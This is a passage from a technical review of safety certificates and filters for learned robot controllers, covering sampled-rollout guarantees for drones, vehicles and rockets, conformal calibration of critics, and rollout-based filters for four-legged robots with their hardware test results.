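That proof covers a drone that replays the stored inputs, while the policy in the tests chooses a new action from each state it reaches. The difference can matter when passing on the left and passing on the right are almost equally good. Suppose the simulated run passes the opponent on the left. If the opponent drifts slightly, the policy may switch to the right halfway through, too late to keep out of the airflow, when replaying the stored inputs would have worked.

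Extending the tube to the reacting policy would require the policy's Lipschitz constant, since errors in the state would then also change the action. If that constant is 1, meaning the acceleration changes by at most 1 metre per second squared per unit of error in the state, the growth factor rises from 1.05 to about 1.15 per step. The starting radius of 0.1 alone then grows to 0.83 after 15 steps. With a constant of 5, the bound exceeds 70 metres, although the chaser's limited acceleration means it could not stray that far.

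A filter can keep the guarantee without such a bound if it stores the last input sequence that passed the check and executes the rest of that sequence when a new check fails. The section on walking robots describes filters of this type.

The guarantee also ends when the chaser reaches the target, which can happen before it passes through the gate. In one of the published flights, the chaser started 2.5 metres before the gate at 0.7 metres per second. At full acceleration it would cover about 2.2 metres in 15 steps of 0.1 seconds, so a certificate of that length could prove that the chaser gets ahead of the opponent, but not that it flies through the gate. Smith and colleagues, whose sampled version of the certificate is described in the next section, switch to a different controller once the chaser is in the target, because the learned policy may take it out again.

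### Fifty flights and a model without tilt

Li and colleagues also flew the race with real Crazyflie quadrotors from 50 starts in the certified set. They report that the chaser overtook safely from all 50, given a full battery and working position sensors. A few other flights crashed because the battery was low or natural light disturbed the motion-capture system that tracked the drones, and the team excluded them as outliers.

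The exclusions are reasonable in a test of the theorem, which assumes that the drone can deliver the acceleration its controller commands and that its position is known to within the ball's radius. But the exclusions make the result less useful as an estimate of how often the system crashes. Even without them, 50 successes in 50 random starts would only show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 6 percent. The starts also covered a small part of the state space, since only the chaser's position varied. The other nine state variables, including both drones' velocities and the opponent's position, were always the same.

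Besides flat batteries, the model leaves out the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The certificate also doesn't cover errors in the chaser's own motion, because the only disturbance acts on the opponent. If the chaser's motors deliver 0.1 metres per second squared less acceleration than its controller demands, the chaser will be 11 centimetres out of place after 1.5 seconds. Added to the sideways error of up to 18 centimetres from the start, that could use up almost the whole radius of the gate. A designer could add a disturbance to the chaser's motion, up to a set limit, and repeat the certification. This would certify fewer states but cover errors up to that limit.

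## Rockets, vehicles and drones: guarantees from sampled rollouts

Each drone certificate covers only a small ball of states, so certifying a whole region would take far too many certificates. Simulating the policy from randomly chosen starting states and counting the failures avoids this problem. Showing that the policy fails from at most 1 percent of a set takes the same number of runs whether the system has two state variables or twelve. However, the result doesn't show where in the set those failures start.

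### Raising the threshold until no run fails

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, used random runs to correct a learned safe set. Their networks came from DeepReach, the equation-fitting method mentioned earlier, and not from reinforcement learning. But the correction needs only a value for each state and a policy to simulate, so it works equally well for a safety critic and its fallback policy:

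1. Draw N states independently at random from those with a value above the current threshold. The first round has no threshold and draws from all states.
2. Simulate the policy from each state until a fixed end time.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest value among the failing states and return to step 1 with new samples.
4. If no run fails, stop and certify every state above the threshold.

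For example, if runs fail from states with values of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the next round tests only states with values above 0.3. Lin and Bansal usually needed three or four rounds.

Their theorem requires

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1).

If the procedure stops with such an N, then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the certified set is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the logarithm is 36.84, so N is 2,000 × 37.84, or 75,683 runs per round. The theorem defines an "unsafe" state as one from which no policy can avoid failure. The proof also limits the fraction of states from which the *learned* policy fails, which is more useful for a safety filter.

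Lin and Bansal tested the correction on a network deliberately trained for only 8,000 passes instead of 100,000. A simulated Dubins car had to stay out of a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. The procedure set the threshold at 0.37, so it certified only states from which the network predicted a clearance of more than 37 centimetres. Of a million new runs from the certified set, 3 failed, while the theorem allows up to 1,000.

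Most of the network's errors were at one heading, but the single threshold also removed good states at every other heading. Lin and Bansal therefore trained a second network to predict how badly a run would go, sorted the states into ten groups by this prediction, and found a threshold for each group. This enlarged the certified set by 35 percent. The second network did not have to be accurate, since they still checked every group with sampled runs.

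With full training, the threshold was −0.0016, so the certified set was slightly larger than the set the network classified as safe. For three cars that had to avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables, the procedure removed 26 percent of the states the network had classified as safe. Of the runs from the remaining states, 5 in a million failed.

The failure rate was also 5 in a million for a rocket with six state variables. But the rocket counts as successful if it gets within 20 metres of the pad's centre line and below an altitude of 20 metres, whatever its speed or orientation. The certificate therefore covers reaching the pad but doesn't guarantee a safe landing.

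### What ε and β mean

The violation level ε bounds the fraction of states in the certified set from which the policy fails before the end time, not the probability that a particular machine will crash. If the samples are spread evenly over the set, this is a fraction of the set's volume.

β accounts only for the chance of an unlucky draw of samples, and reducing it takes far fewer extra runs than reducing ε by the same factor. At ε = 0.001, lowering β from 0.001 to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the number of runs per round from 15,816 to 75,683, while making ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many runs. A β of 10⁻¹⁶ makes an unlucky draw far less likely than a programming error in the simulator, which neither β nor ε accounts for.

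The formula also gives more runs than necessary. If more than a fraction ε of the states in a set fail, the probability that N runs all succeed is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, 36,823 runs without a failure would be enough. The extra runs allow for repeated attempts, since each new round gives a bad set another chance to pass. With 75,683 runs, that chance is about 10⁻³³ per round, so even after a million rounds the total probability would be far below β.

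### Accepting 731 failures

A single failing state with a high value can raise the threshold and remove a large part of the set. Drawing more samples makes such an outlier more likely to appear, so extra computing time tends to shrink the certified set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore keep the set fixed and count the failures. If k of N runs fail, they choose ε so that

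Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if exactly a share ε of the set fails. When this probability is at most β, a failing share of ε or more is no longer a believable explanation for so few failures.

For the three cars, they used 3,684,118 runs and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The largest set without a failure filled 0.56 of the state space, and the formula gave a safety level of 99.999 percent. In a larger set, which filled 0.81 of the state space, 731 runs (0.020 percent) failed. For that set, the formula gave a guaranteed limit of 0.026 percent on failures, or a safety level of 99.974 percent.

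The certified volume grew by 45 percent, but the permitted share of failing states grew about 26-fold. Nearly all the failures must come from the added states, because the smaller set had none. The added states make up about 31 percent of the larger set, so roughly 0.06 percent of them fail, three times the average for the whole set. They also have the lowest values in the set, so they lie near the edge where a safety filter switches to the fallback policy.

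Lin and Bansal also derived the formula from conformal prediction, the calibration method described in the section on image-based critics. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found an error in this derivation. Conformal prediction requires the user to choose the error rate before seeing the calibration data, but Lin and Bansal calculated it from the number of failures they observed.

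The binomial formula remains valid because it also follows from an ordinary test on new samples. This test allows any number of failures and requires only that the set be fixed before the samples are drawn. Dietrich and colleagues also repaired the conformal derivation by making it hold for every number of failures at once. In their example with 1,500 samples, this raised the limit on the error from 2.3 to 2.8 percent.

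Trying many thresholds on the same samples and keeping the best one violates the requirement of a fixed set. This hardly matters when β is 10⁻¹⁶, because testing 1,000 thresholds raises the chance of a wrong certificate to at most 10⁻¹³, but the same search could leave no guarantee when β is 0.001.

### Retraining on the results of the runs

A threshold can separate good states from bad ones only if the critic ranks them in roughly the right order. The critic failed to do this when Lin and Bansal added a no-go zone, 100 metres high and 10 metres wide, to the left of the rocket's landing pad and also prohibited the rocket from dropping below the pad. At a safety level of 99.99 percent, they could not certify any part of the state space.

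They then simulated the learned policy from many states and retrained the network to predict the results, so it now estimates the value of that policy instead of the best policy. In retraining, cautious errors counted only a thousandth as much as optimistic ones.

| System | State variables | Certified volume before retraining | Certified volume after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
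| Rocket | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

Retraining changed the critic but not the policy, so the original policy could already bring the rocket safely to the pad from nearly all of the states in the 0.19 that Lin and Bansal later certified. This was not apparent earlier because the original critic did not separate those states from others where the policy failed.

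For the rocket without no-go zones, many of the recovered states lay at the lower left of the state space. From there, the rocket's path led below the region the network had trained on, so the values were wrong, but the policy's actions were evidently still good enough.

### Calibrating critics trained by reinforcement learning

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies similar methods to critics trained with the discounted safety Bellman backup. It uses the ten-variable highway task from the previous section.

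The first stage simulated the fallback policy from 10,000 states and measured how far the critic had overestimated each result. The filter's threshold was then raised by q, an amount at least as large as about 94 percent of these overestimates. The five critics differed only in their random starting weights.

| Critic | Added to the threshold (q) | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
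| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

The task controller alone had violations in 46 percent of runs, so every filter helped. But the critics that needed the largest corrections still had the most violations after correction, so the size of the correction was a good indicator of a poor critic.

Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold can even cause failures. The fallback policy was trained mainly on states where the car was about to enter the unsafe set. With a higher threshold, it takes over much earlier, in states that were rare in its training. Lowering the permitted error rate, which raises the threshold, did not steadily reduce violations, although 50 runs are too few to show a clear trend.

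Another weakness of the first stage is that it compares the critic with the *discounted* result of each run, which can be positive even if the run ends in a crash, as on the trolley's track. With γ = 0.99 and margins of 1 and −1, a crash after 100 steps still gives +0.27. The highway runs lasted up to 200 steps, so the first stage could count a run that crashed late as confirming a positive critic value.

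The second stage avoids both problems. It freezes the complete system of task controller, filter and fallback policy, runs it from new random starts, and counts the runs that enter the failure set at any time. This tests the states that actually arise under the filter, and it counts late crashes without discounting them. The proof repeats the conformal step that Dietrich and colleagues criticise, but the binomial formula again gives a valid result. With the best critic, one of 50 runs failed, which gives 95 percent confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 9 percent of runs.

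### Two sampled certificates for the drone race

Smith and colleagues applied sampling to the 12-variable drone race and combined a certificate for a large region with a more precise one for the drone's surroundings.

The *global certificate* is a sampled version of the tube around a simulated run. The program measures the tube's radius from simulations instead of calculating it from Lipschitz constants. It draws 158 pairs of starting states, with the second state of each pair in a small ball around the first. It simulates the learned policy from the first state and replays the same inputs from the second. The tube's radius at each time step is the largest distance between the two runs at that step, over all pairs. The program then reduces the simulated margins accordingly, as in the original tube check.

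The *local certificate* recovers good states that this method rejects. When the drone is outside the global region, the program finds the nearest point on that region's edge and draws 158 states from a ball around it. It then runs the learned policy itself from each state. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude that run's starting state and draws new samples.

While the drone is inside either certified region, the learned policy flies it. Otherwise a model-based controller takes over. This controller uses the equations of motion to simulate many variations of the learned policy's inputs and steers towards the nearest certified region. In tests from 500 simulated starts, the combination reached the gate safely and ahead of the opponent more often than the learned policy alone, the model-based controller alone, or several controllers that used other safety methods.

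The sample size of 158 comes from Lin and Bansal's formula with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. The formula gives 158.2, so it strictly requires 159 runs. The missing run makes no practical difference to the local certificate, because 158 runs without a failure still establish a failure rate of at most 4.3 percent at the same β.

Smith and colleagues leave open how to certify the whole process of shrinking and retesting the ball, but a simple argument is enough here. A ball with a failing share above 10 percent has at most a 0.9¹⁵⁸ chance of passing one test, or about 6 in 100 million. Even over 10,000 tests, the probability of a wrong certificate is therefore less than 0.001.

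### One sample size for 31 time steps

A more serious problem is that the global certificate's 158-sample formula covers only a single measured number, such as the tube's radius at one time step. The tube in the experiments has 31 radii, one for the start and one for each of 30 steps, and the certificate needs all of them to hold in the same run. If a different tenth of the pairs broke the radius limit at each of ten steps, every pair would break it at some step, even though no radius failed for more than 10 percent of pairs.

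The theorem nevertheless gives the whole certificate the same ε as a single step. Its proof shows that the margins at each step are correct with 90 percent probability, then combines the steps without accounting for their separate errors. Adding up the permitted errors would give 31 × 0.1 = 3.1, which is more than 1, so the resulting bound would provide no guarantee.

The general form of the sample-size formula replaces the 1 in the brackets with the number of measured quantities. For 31 radii, it requires 20 × (6.91 + 31), or 759 pairs. A sharper binomial version, which Dietrich and colleagues also give, requires about 500. With only 158 pairs, the binomial version limits the share of pairs that leave the tube at some step to about 30 percent instead of 10 percent.

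The true share may be much lower, because a pair that drifts far apart by one step will usually still be far apart at the next, but the proof does not establish this. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem directly by testing whole trajectories. It first builds the tube, then simulates new runs and counts each run as one failure if it leaves the tube at any time. In its example, 138 of 1,500 runs did so, which proved a limit of 14.4 percent at β = 10⁻⁹. Each run gives a single yes-or-no result, so the number of time steps does not affect the formula.

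Even with enough samples, the global certificate from Smith and colleagues would limit the share of all samples that are both certified and unsafe, and they draw those samples from a region larger than the certified set. Lin and Bansal sample only inside the certified set, so their ε limits the unsafe share of that set. If the certified set makes up 40 percent of Smith and colleagues' samples, a limit of 10 percent allows a quarter of the set to be unsafe. If it makes up less than 10 percent, the same limit allows the entire set to be unsafe.

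Smith and colleagues state that both values of ε apply to the sampling distributions, not to the states the drone visits in flight. They give no safety guarantee while the drone is outside the certified regions, and it can recover only if it can still reach one. They chose ε = 0.1 because a smaller value would have required too many simulations during flight. All their tests were in simulation, and a full calculation took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step.

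The paper suggests computing the global certificate for all 12 variables in advance to save time. The tested version checks 468 chaser positions for the opponent's current state. With 20 grid points per variable, the complete table would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries.

### Failing states can lie close together

If 0.1 percent of a set fails, the theorem allows those failures to be concentrated in one region rather than scattered as isolated points. Dietrich and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. A smaller ball inside it with radius ε^(1/d) contains a share ε of the volume, so all the failures could lie in that smaller ball.

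| Example | State variables | ε | Radius of a ball containing all the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car | 3 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Rocket | 6 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Three cars | 9 | 0.001 | 0.46 |
| Drone race | 12 | 0.1 | 0.83 |

In nine dimensions, a failing region can extend almost halfway from the centre of the set to its edge and still contain only a thousandth of the set's volume. A machine that enters this region and relies on the fallback policy will fail every time.

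A Lipschitz constant can rule out such a region, but only with very many samples. Suppose the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states, and the engineer wants to prove that no run violates it by more than a small amount a. Dietrich and colleagues show that the proof takes on the order of (L/a)^d samples, where d is the number of state variables. With L = 1, a = 0.1 and d = 12, that is 10¹² runs, the same as the number of points in the grid that was too large to check in the previous section. They conclude that turning a statistical guarantee into one for every state is rarely worth the effort when sampling is acceptable.

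### When the machine visits other states

A machine usually visits states with a different distribution from the test samples. If it is never more than c times as likely as the sampling procedure to be in any given region, the share of its visited states that lead to failure is at most cε. Suppose a filter always hands over in the outer 2 percent of the certified set and is equally likely to do so anywhere in that layer. Then c is 50, and a certificate with ε = 0.001 allows up to 5 percent of handovers to fail. The engineer can avoid this looser bound by drawing test states from recorded handovers, but has to repeat the test whenever the task controller or the threshold changes.

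*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes guarantees that allow for a change in distribution, provided the difference between the test distribution and the one in use stays within a known limit. Someone has to estimate or assume that limit. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports case studies in which the difference always exceeded the permitted limit, even for data that were supposed to come from the original distribution. The monitors missed their target of 90 percent correct coverage in nearly all cases.

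The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter while the machine is running. It compares the critic's value before and after each step and changes the threshold when the two disagree. The guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the critic classifies as unsafe. A critic that gives every state the same positive value would satisfy this guarantee no matter how often the machine crashed.

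### Errors that random runs do not find

In both studies, Lin and Bansal simulated systems without disturbances and left worst-case disturbances for future work. Adding random wind to the simulator would not cover the worst case, because random pushes largely cancel out, as they did in the drone tests. If 50 independent gusts are each equally likely to push left or right, all 50 push the same way in about two of every 10¹⁵ runs.

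The same problem arises when the machine estimates its own state inaccurately. The simulations in these studies give the policy the true position and speed, while a real machine must infer them from sensors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats the estimation error as an opponent. It keeps the controller fixed, allows the estimate to differ from the true state by up to a stated amount, and computes the worst outcome on a grid.

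One of their examples is a rover that navigates in the dark at 1 metre per second. With its headlights off, its possible position error grows by 10 centimetres per second along each axis. For every state on the grid, they also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors and recorded the worst result. These runs missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. The calculation also produced the sequences of errors that led to collisions, which shows that the missed failures could occur in the model.

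The results of the random runs had settled within the first 1,000 runs, even though dangerous cases were missing. Stable results were therefore not evidence that the runs had covered those cases, and a few thousand more runs would hardly have helped.

Lin and colleagues used the worst-case results to decide when the rover needs its headlights, which remove the error but use a lot of energy. For each state, they calculated how long the rover could drive in the dark before the worst errors might make a collision unavoidable even with perfect vision. Switching on the lights before then keeps the rover safe in the model.

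The worst-case method still needs a limit on the errors. In a second example, an aircraft taxies along a runway at 5 metres per second while a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. Lin and colleagues chose limits that covered a given share of the errors on test images. They could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds when the limits covered up to 99.68 percent of those errors. At 99.7 percent, the aircraft could leave the runway under the original controller, but controllers with different settings still passed.

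The proof covers only runs in which every error stays within the limits. The aircraft processes ten images a second, or 200 in a 20-second run. If each image has an independent 0.32 percent chance of producing an error outside the limits, about 47 percent of runs contain at least one such error. The proof does not cover these runs, though most may still be safe, because one bad estimate need not push the aircraft off the runway.

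A controller could also become more careful when its estimate is poor. Lin and colleagues leave this problem open because the standard reachability equation assumes that the controller knows the true state. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) addresses it by adding two things to the state variables: the estimate and its covariance matrix, which describes the estimate's uncertainty. The safety value then depends on how reliable the current estimate is, and the method gives a probabilistic guarantee for each state. But the additional variables make the problem much larger. For the rocket, which has six state variables, the covariance matrix alone has 21 distinct entries.

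## Walking robots: simulating the fallback policy before each action

Tests on sampled starting states give an average result, but a robot in operation needs a check of its current state. A filter can do this check during operation by simulating the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. The critic still helps train the fallback policy, but the filter no longer relies on the critic's values.

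This idea goes back to the "untrusted oracle" of 2021. *ISAACS* applies it to a simulated race car with five state variables, and *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to four-legged robots with 36. In both papers, a second learned policy, the adversary, supplies the disturbances during training.

### Why a safe action always exists

The simulated run has to end in a *terminal set*, a region already known to be safe. For a walking robot, this can be a stable stance that a known controller can hold forever. The filter then follows three rules:

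1. Simulate the proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, for at most H steps.
2. If the run reaches the terminal set without a failure on the way, execute the action and store the rest of the run as the current plan.
3. If it does not, execute the next action of the stored plan. Once the plan has reached the terminal set, the known controller takes over.

Suppose the simulation is exact and the robot starts with a stored plan. If the proposed action passes, the robot executes it and reaches the first state of the simulated run. The rest of that run is a valid plan from there, because it leads to the terminal set without a failure. If the action does not pass, the robot takes one step of the old plan, and the rest of the old plan remains valid. Either way, the robot has a valid plan at the next step, so it always has a safe action and never fails. Control engineers call this property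 *recursive feasibility*.

Even a fallback policy that always made the robot fall would not endanger it. Every action that led out of the terminal set would fail the check, so the filter would keep the robot in its stance.

How much such caution reduces performance depends on the filter. A perfect filter overrides only actions that could take the system out of the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind such a filter can eventually come as close as desired to the performance of the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place afterwards. The theorem does not cover a rollout filter with an imperfect fallback policy, because that filter also rejects safe actions after which only a better policy could keep the system safe.

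### A cliff beyond the end of the simulation

The proof fails without a terminal set. Suppose a vehicle moves 1 metre per step towards a cliff 100 metres away, and full braking reduces its speed by 0.004 metres per step each step. Stopping takes 250 steps and 125 metres, so the vehicle will go over the edge whatever it does. If a filter simulates only 50 steps of full braking and checks only for failures, the simulated vehicle is still 55 metres from the edge at the end, so the filter lets the task controller keep driving. The filter first detects a failure about 45 metres from the edge, 80 metres past the last point where braking could have stopped the vehicle in time.

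If the check also requires the vehicle to stop within the 50 steps, the filter keeps its speed at or below 0.2 metres per step, the highest speed from which it can stop in that time. With a short simulation, the vehicle then drives slowly instead of crashing.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated walking robot. When the check required a stable stance at the end, no run ended in a fall, even with a simulation of only 10 steps, but the filter intervened more often. Without that requirement, the robot fell more often with short simulations than when the task controller ran with no filter.

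The theorem in *ISAACS* guarantees safety for only H + 1 steps after a passed check, because it does not require a terminal set. A remark after the proof extends the guarantee to unlimited time if every accepted run also reaches a terminal set, in which the system can stay under all permitted disturbances.

Kim and colleagues make the same distinction for their 2026 filter, which simulates a library of fallback policies. A safe simulated run of an arbitrary fallback policy proves safety only until the end of that run, and only if the robot follows that policy. It does not prove that the filter will find a permissible action at the next step. That stronger guarantee requires every policy in the library to lead to a terminal set and to satisfy the conditions for a control barrier function. It also requires the dynamics and constraints to stay fixed.

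### Movements that come to rest by themselves

For some systems, the movement itself ends in a terminal set. A robot arm that learns a task from demonstrations can follow a velocity field, which assigns a direction and speed to every position and leads the arm to a single end point. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) shows that a finite simulation of such a movement can prove safety for all time, provided that the arm comes within a distance η of the end point in a time that can be calculated and that no obstacle is that close to the end point.

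If the arm approaches its end point exponentially, the required simulation time is

T = (2/α) × ln( √(c₂/c₁) × D/η ),

where D is the starting distance, α is the rate of approach, and c₁ and c₂ are constants from the proof of stability. With α = 1 per second and equal constants, an arm that starts 1 metre away is within 1 centimetre of the end point after about 9.2 seconds, and it stays there. A collision can therefore only happen during those 9.2 seconds, so a simulation of that length settles the question either way.

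The states that pass this test form the largest obstacle-free set that the original movement never leaves. Vats and colleagues conclude that their certificate is the least conservative available, but this holds only for the original movement. A state that fails the test may still be safe if the arm takes a detour. When a state fails, their filter changes the movement so that the safety value rises towards zero, but the proof does not show that the arm avoids the obstacle in the meantime.

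### Training against an adversary

Most robots' movement does not settle by itself, and disturbances push the robot off its simulated path. *ISAACS* trains three networks together: a critic, a fallback policy and an adversary that chooses disturbances within a stated limit. The critic scores each combination of state, control and disturbance. Training changes the fallback policy to raise this score and the adversary to lower it.

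Training updates the adversary several times for each update of the fallback policy, so the adversary can adapt to the policy it currently faces. To prevent the fallback policy from learning to beat only the latest adversary, the program keeps a leaderboard of earlier versions and draws each episode's opponent from it, favoring those that win most often.

The test car drove along a road 1.2 metres wide with five obstacles. Hsu and colleagues compared the networks with a grid solution with 91 million values. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 percent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 percent. Against the worst disturbances from the grid solution, the learned fallback policy failed when started from 10.4 percent of the states from which the best controller stayed safe.

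They then compared filters from 395 starting states. From each state, the task controller alone would have violated a constraint, but the fallback policy alone could keep the car safe against the worst disturbances. A failure therefore meant that the filter had allowed a task controller action it should have overridden.

| How the filter decides | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic's value | 94% |
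| Critic's value of at least 0.05 | 100% |
| One simulated run against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Simulated run with room for every permitted disturbance, 50 steps | 100% |

The critic with a threshold did as well as the most careful rollout and intervened about as often. But the threshold has to be tuned by hand, which is difficult before a robot is in use, and no theorem supports it.

### Four-legged robots

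Nguyen and colleagues' model has 36 state variables, which describe the torso's position, orientation and motion and the angles and speeds of 12 joints. The adversary can push or pull the torso with up to 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. Training takes place only on flat ground. The robot has fallen if any part other than a foot touches the ground. The terminal set is a low, almost motionless stance on four feet, which a simple leg controller maintains.

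The filter simulates the fallback policy against the adversary once, for up to 300 steps or three seconds. It lets the task controller continue if the simulated robot reaches the stance without falling. In the hardware tests, people pulled a Spirit S40 robot with a rope, or the robot crossed a slope and two foam mounds that were not part of its training. The critic filter used for comparison had a tuned threshold.

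| Spirit S40 robot | Rollout filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, rope tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs of up to about 55 newtons withstood | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs without a fall, irregular ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Time steps overridden, tugs / irregular ground | 17% / 19% | 10% / 22% | – |
| Average time to the goal, irregular ground | 41 s | 34 s | 16 s |

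With ten runs per filter, chance could explain some of these differences. If the two filters were equally good, the rollout filter would lead by at least this much in nearly one in five comparisons for the tugs, but only about one in 60 for the irregular ground. Nguyen and colleagues caution that nobody can repeat a tug exactly. The lowest peak force in a failed run was 52.7 newtons with the rollout filter, just above the design limit, and 40 newtons with the critic filter.

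On a second robot, a Unitree Go2, the rollout filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs, and the two falls both involved forces of more than 100 newtons. With the manufacturer's walking controller and no filter, the robot stayed upright in 7 of 10 runs, so the filter's advantage on this robot was small.

The fallback policy combines the learned policy with the stance controller, and switching between them seems to make the robot less stable than either one alone. With the combination, the strongest pull the S40 withstood was between 59 and 99 newtons, depending on the direction. It withstood at least 100 newtons with the learned policy alone and at least 140 with the stance controller alone. But the rollout simulates the combination, so its predictions can reflect this weakness.

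The recursive-feasibility proof does not strictly cover these robots, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the terminal set by experiment. The set limits the torso to 10 degrees of rotation and 0.2 metres of movement per second along each axis, but there is no proof that the stance controller keeps the robot within these limits under every 50-newton push.

### An attacker trained to beat the filter

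The check can also fail against an opponent stronger than the one it simulates. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in simulation by training a new attacker against each finished controller and playing 1,000 games with each pairing of controller and attacker. The rollout filter kept the robot safe in 84 to 89 percent of games under random pushes, but in 3 percent against the attacker trained to beat it. The critic filter kept the robot safe in 44 percent of games against its own attacker and in 10 percent against the rollout filter's attacker.

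Failure may have been unavoidable from some of the starting states, but the results under random pushes suggest that it was avoidable from most of them. With the learned policy in control throughout, the robot stayed safe in 17 percent of games against the attacker that beat the filter, which is better than the filter did.

The race car shows how such failures arise. In 12 percent of the states from which the car's fallback policy failed against the worst disturbances, the simulated match against the learned adversary had predicted safety. A prediction of failure is more reliable, because if the simulated match ends in a fall, the adversary has found a permitted disturbance that defeats the proposed action and this fallback policy, at least in the model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the filter should not be in sole charge of a system where catastrophic failure is unacceptable.

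Better training may produce a stronger adversary. For its touchdown game, which has 62 observed variables and 12 controls, *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the training method from *MAGICS* (2024). *MAGICS* proves that the method converges locally, but the proof does not rule out very different attacks.

The alternative is to stop relying on the adversary at run time. The most thorough filter in *ISAACS* first simulates the path the car would take under the fallback policy without disturbances. It then computes a controller that steers the car back towards this path, and a tube that contains every deviation the permitted disturbances could cause. The proposed action passes only if the whole tube avoids failures and the controller's corrections stay within the car's control limits.

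These corrections keep the tube narrow. Suppose a disturbance adds at most 0.1 to the deviation at each step. If the controller also removes a fifth of the existing deviation at each step, the deviation never exceeds 0.5. Without corrections, it could reach 5 after 50 steps. The certificate for the drone race had no such corrections because it replayed stored inputs.

The proof covers the tracking controller, which the filter executes when a new check fails. However, the tube is based on a linear approximation of the car's motion and needs a bound on the approximation error at each step. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues instead widened the disturbance limits by 5 percent, which is plausible but not proven to cover the error. Tubes also make a filter more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues cite five times as many overrides as with an exact filter, and they chose the single simulated match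 for the walking robots to avoid this.

### When the machine differs from its simulator

Even a complete tube covers only the disturbances in the model. The 50-newton force on the walking robots also represents modelling errors, but only those that a force on the torso could reproduce. Such a force could not reproduce the effect of a foot sinking into foam, so the ten successful runs on irregular ground are encouraging, but no guarantee covers them.

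Kim and colleagues tested how the filters perform when the dynamics change. A simulated car drove at 10 metres per second towards one or two obstacles on a patch of black ice with a quarter of the normal friction. The filters had no information about the lower friction until the car reached the ice. Emergency braking had been a valid fallback on the dry road, but filters that relied on it failed in 62 to 78 percent of trials.

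Their own filter simulates several policies: braking, a lane change in either direction, and the task controller itself. It discards those whose simulated runs violate a constraint, then selects the remaining policy that leaves the widest range of permissible actions. It changes the task controller's action only as much as needed to stay within that range. The filter had no failures in 100 trials, which gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate in such trials is below about 3 percent. The theoretical guarantee does not apply because it requires fixed dynamics.

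A library also helps when the surroundings change. In a simulated hospital, stretchers as wide as the corridor approached a delivery robot faster than it could retreat, so it had to move into a side room. The library filter succeeded in 86 of 100 cases, compared with at most 14 for filters with a single fallback policy. Two other filters also had several policies but selected the one that changed the current action least, and they succeeded in 0 and 1 cases. With the library filter, the robot still collided or ran out of permissible actions in 12 cases, which the filter's finite-time guarantee does not rule out.

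Kim and colleagues also prove that a library contains a safe policy if one of its simulated paths stays close enough to a safe path. For example, if some policy would keep a robot at least half a metre from every obstacle, the simulated path must always stay less than half a metre from that policy's path for the proof to apply. The filter cannot check this condition during operation because the safe path is unknown.

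If the simulator is a learned network, its predictions are unreliable far from the training data. Seo and Bajcsy therefore stop each predicted trajectory during training as soon as a detector flags the next state as too unfamiliar. A run-time filter could treat such a stop as a failed check.

### Computing time

The robot keeps moving while the filter computes, so a valid plan has to include everything the robot does before the next decision arrives. The walking robots requested a decision from an external computer about 3.5 times a second, and wireless transmission caused about 70 percent of the delay. To allow for this delay, the filter makes one decision for every ten steps. If 300 steps last three seconds, ten steps last 0.1 seconds, but at 3.5 requests a second, decisions arrive almost 0.3 seconds apart. Unless the robot and the simulation count steps differently, the plan does not cover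 all of that time.

Policies in a library do not depend on each other, so a computer can simulate them in parallel. For a simulated drone in a warehouse, increasing the number of flight directions in the library from 4 to 64 reduced failures from 8 percent to none in 100 trials. The average computing time on a laptop rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds. But a guarantee depends on the slowest calculation rather than the average, and the filter needs a safe default for any calculation that finishes late.

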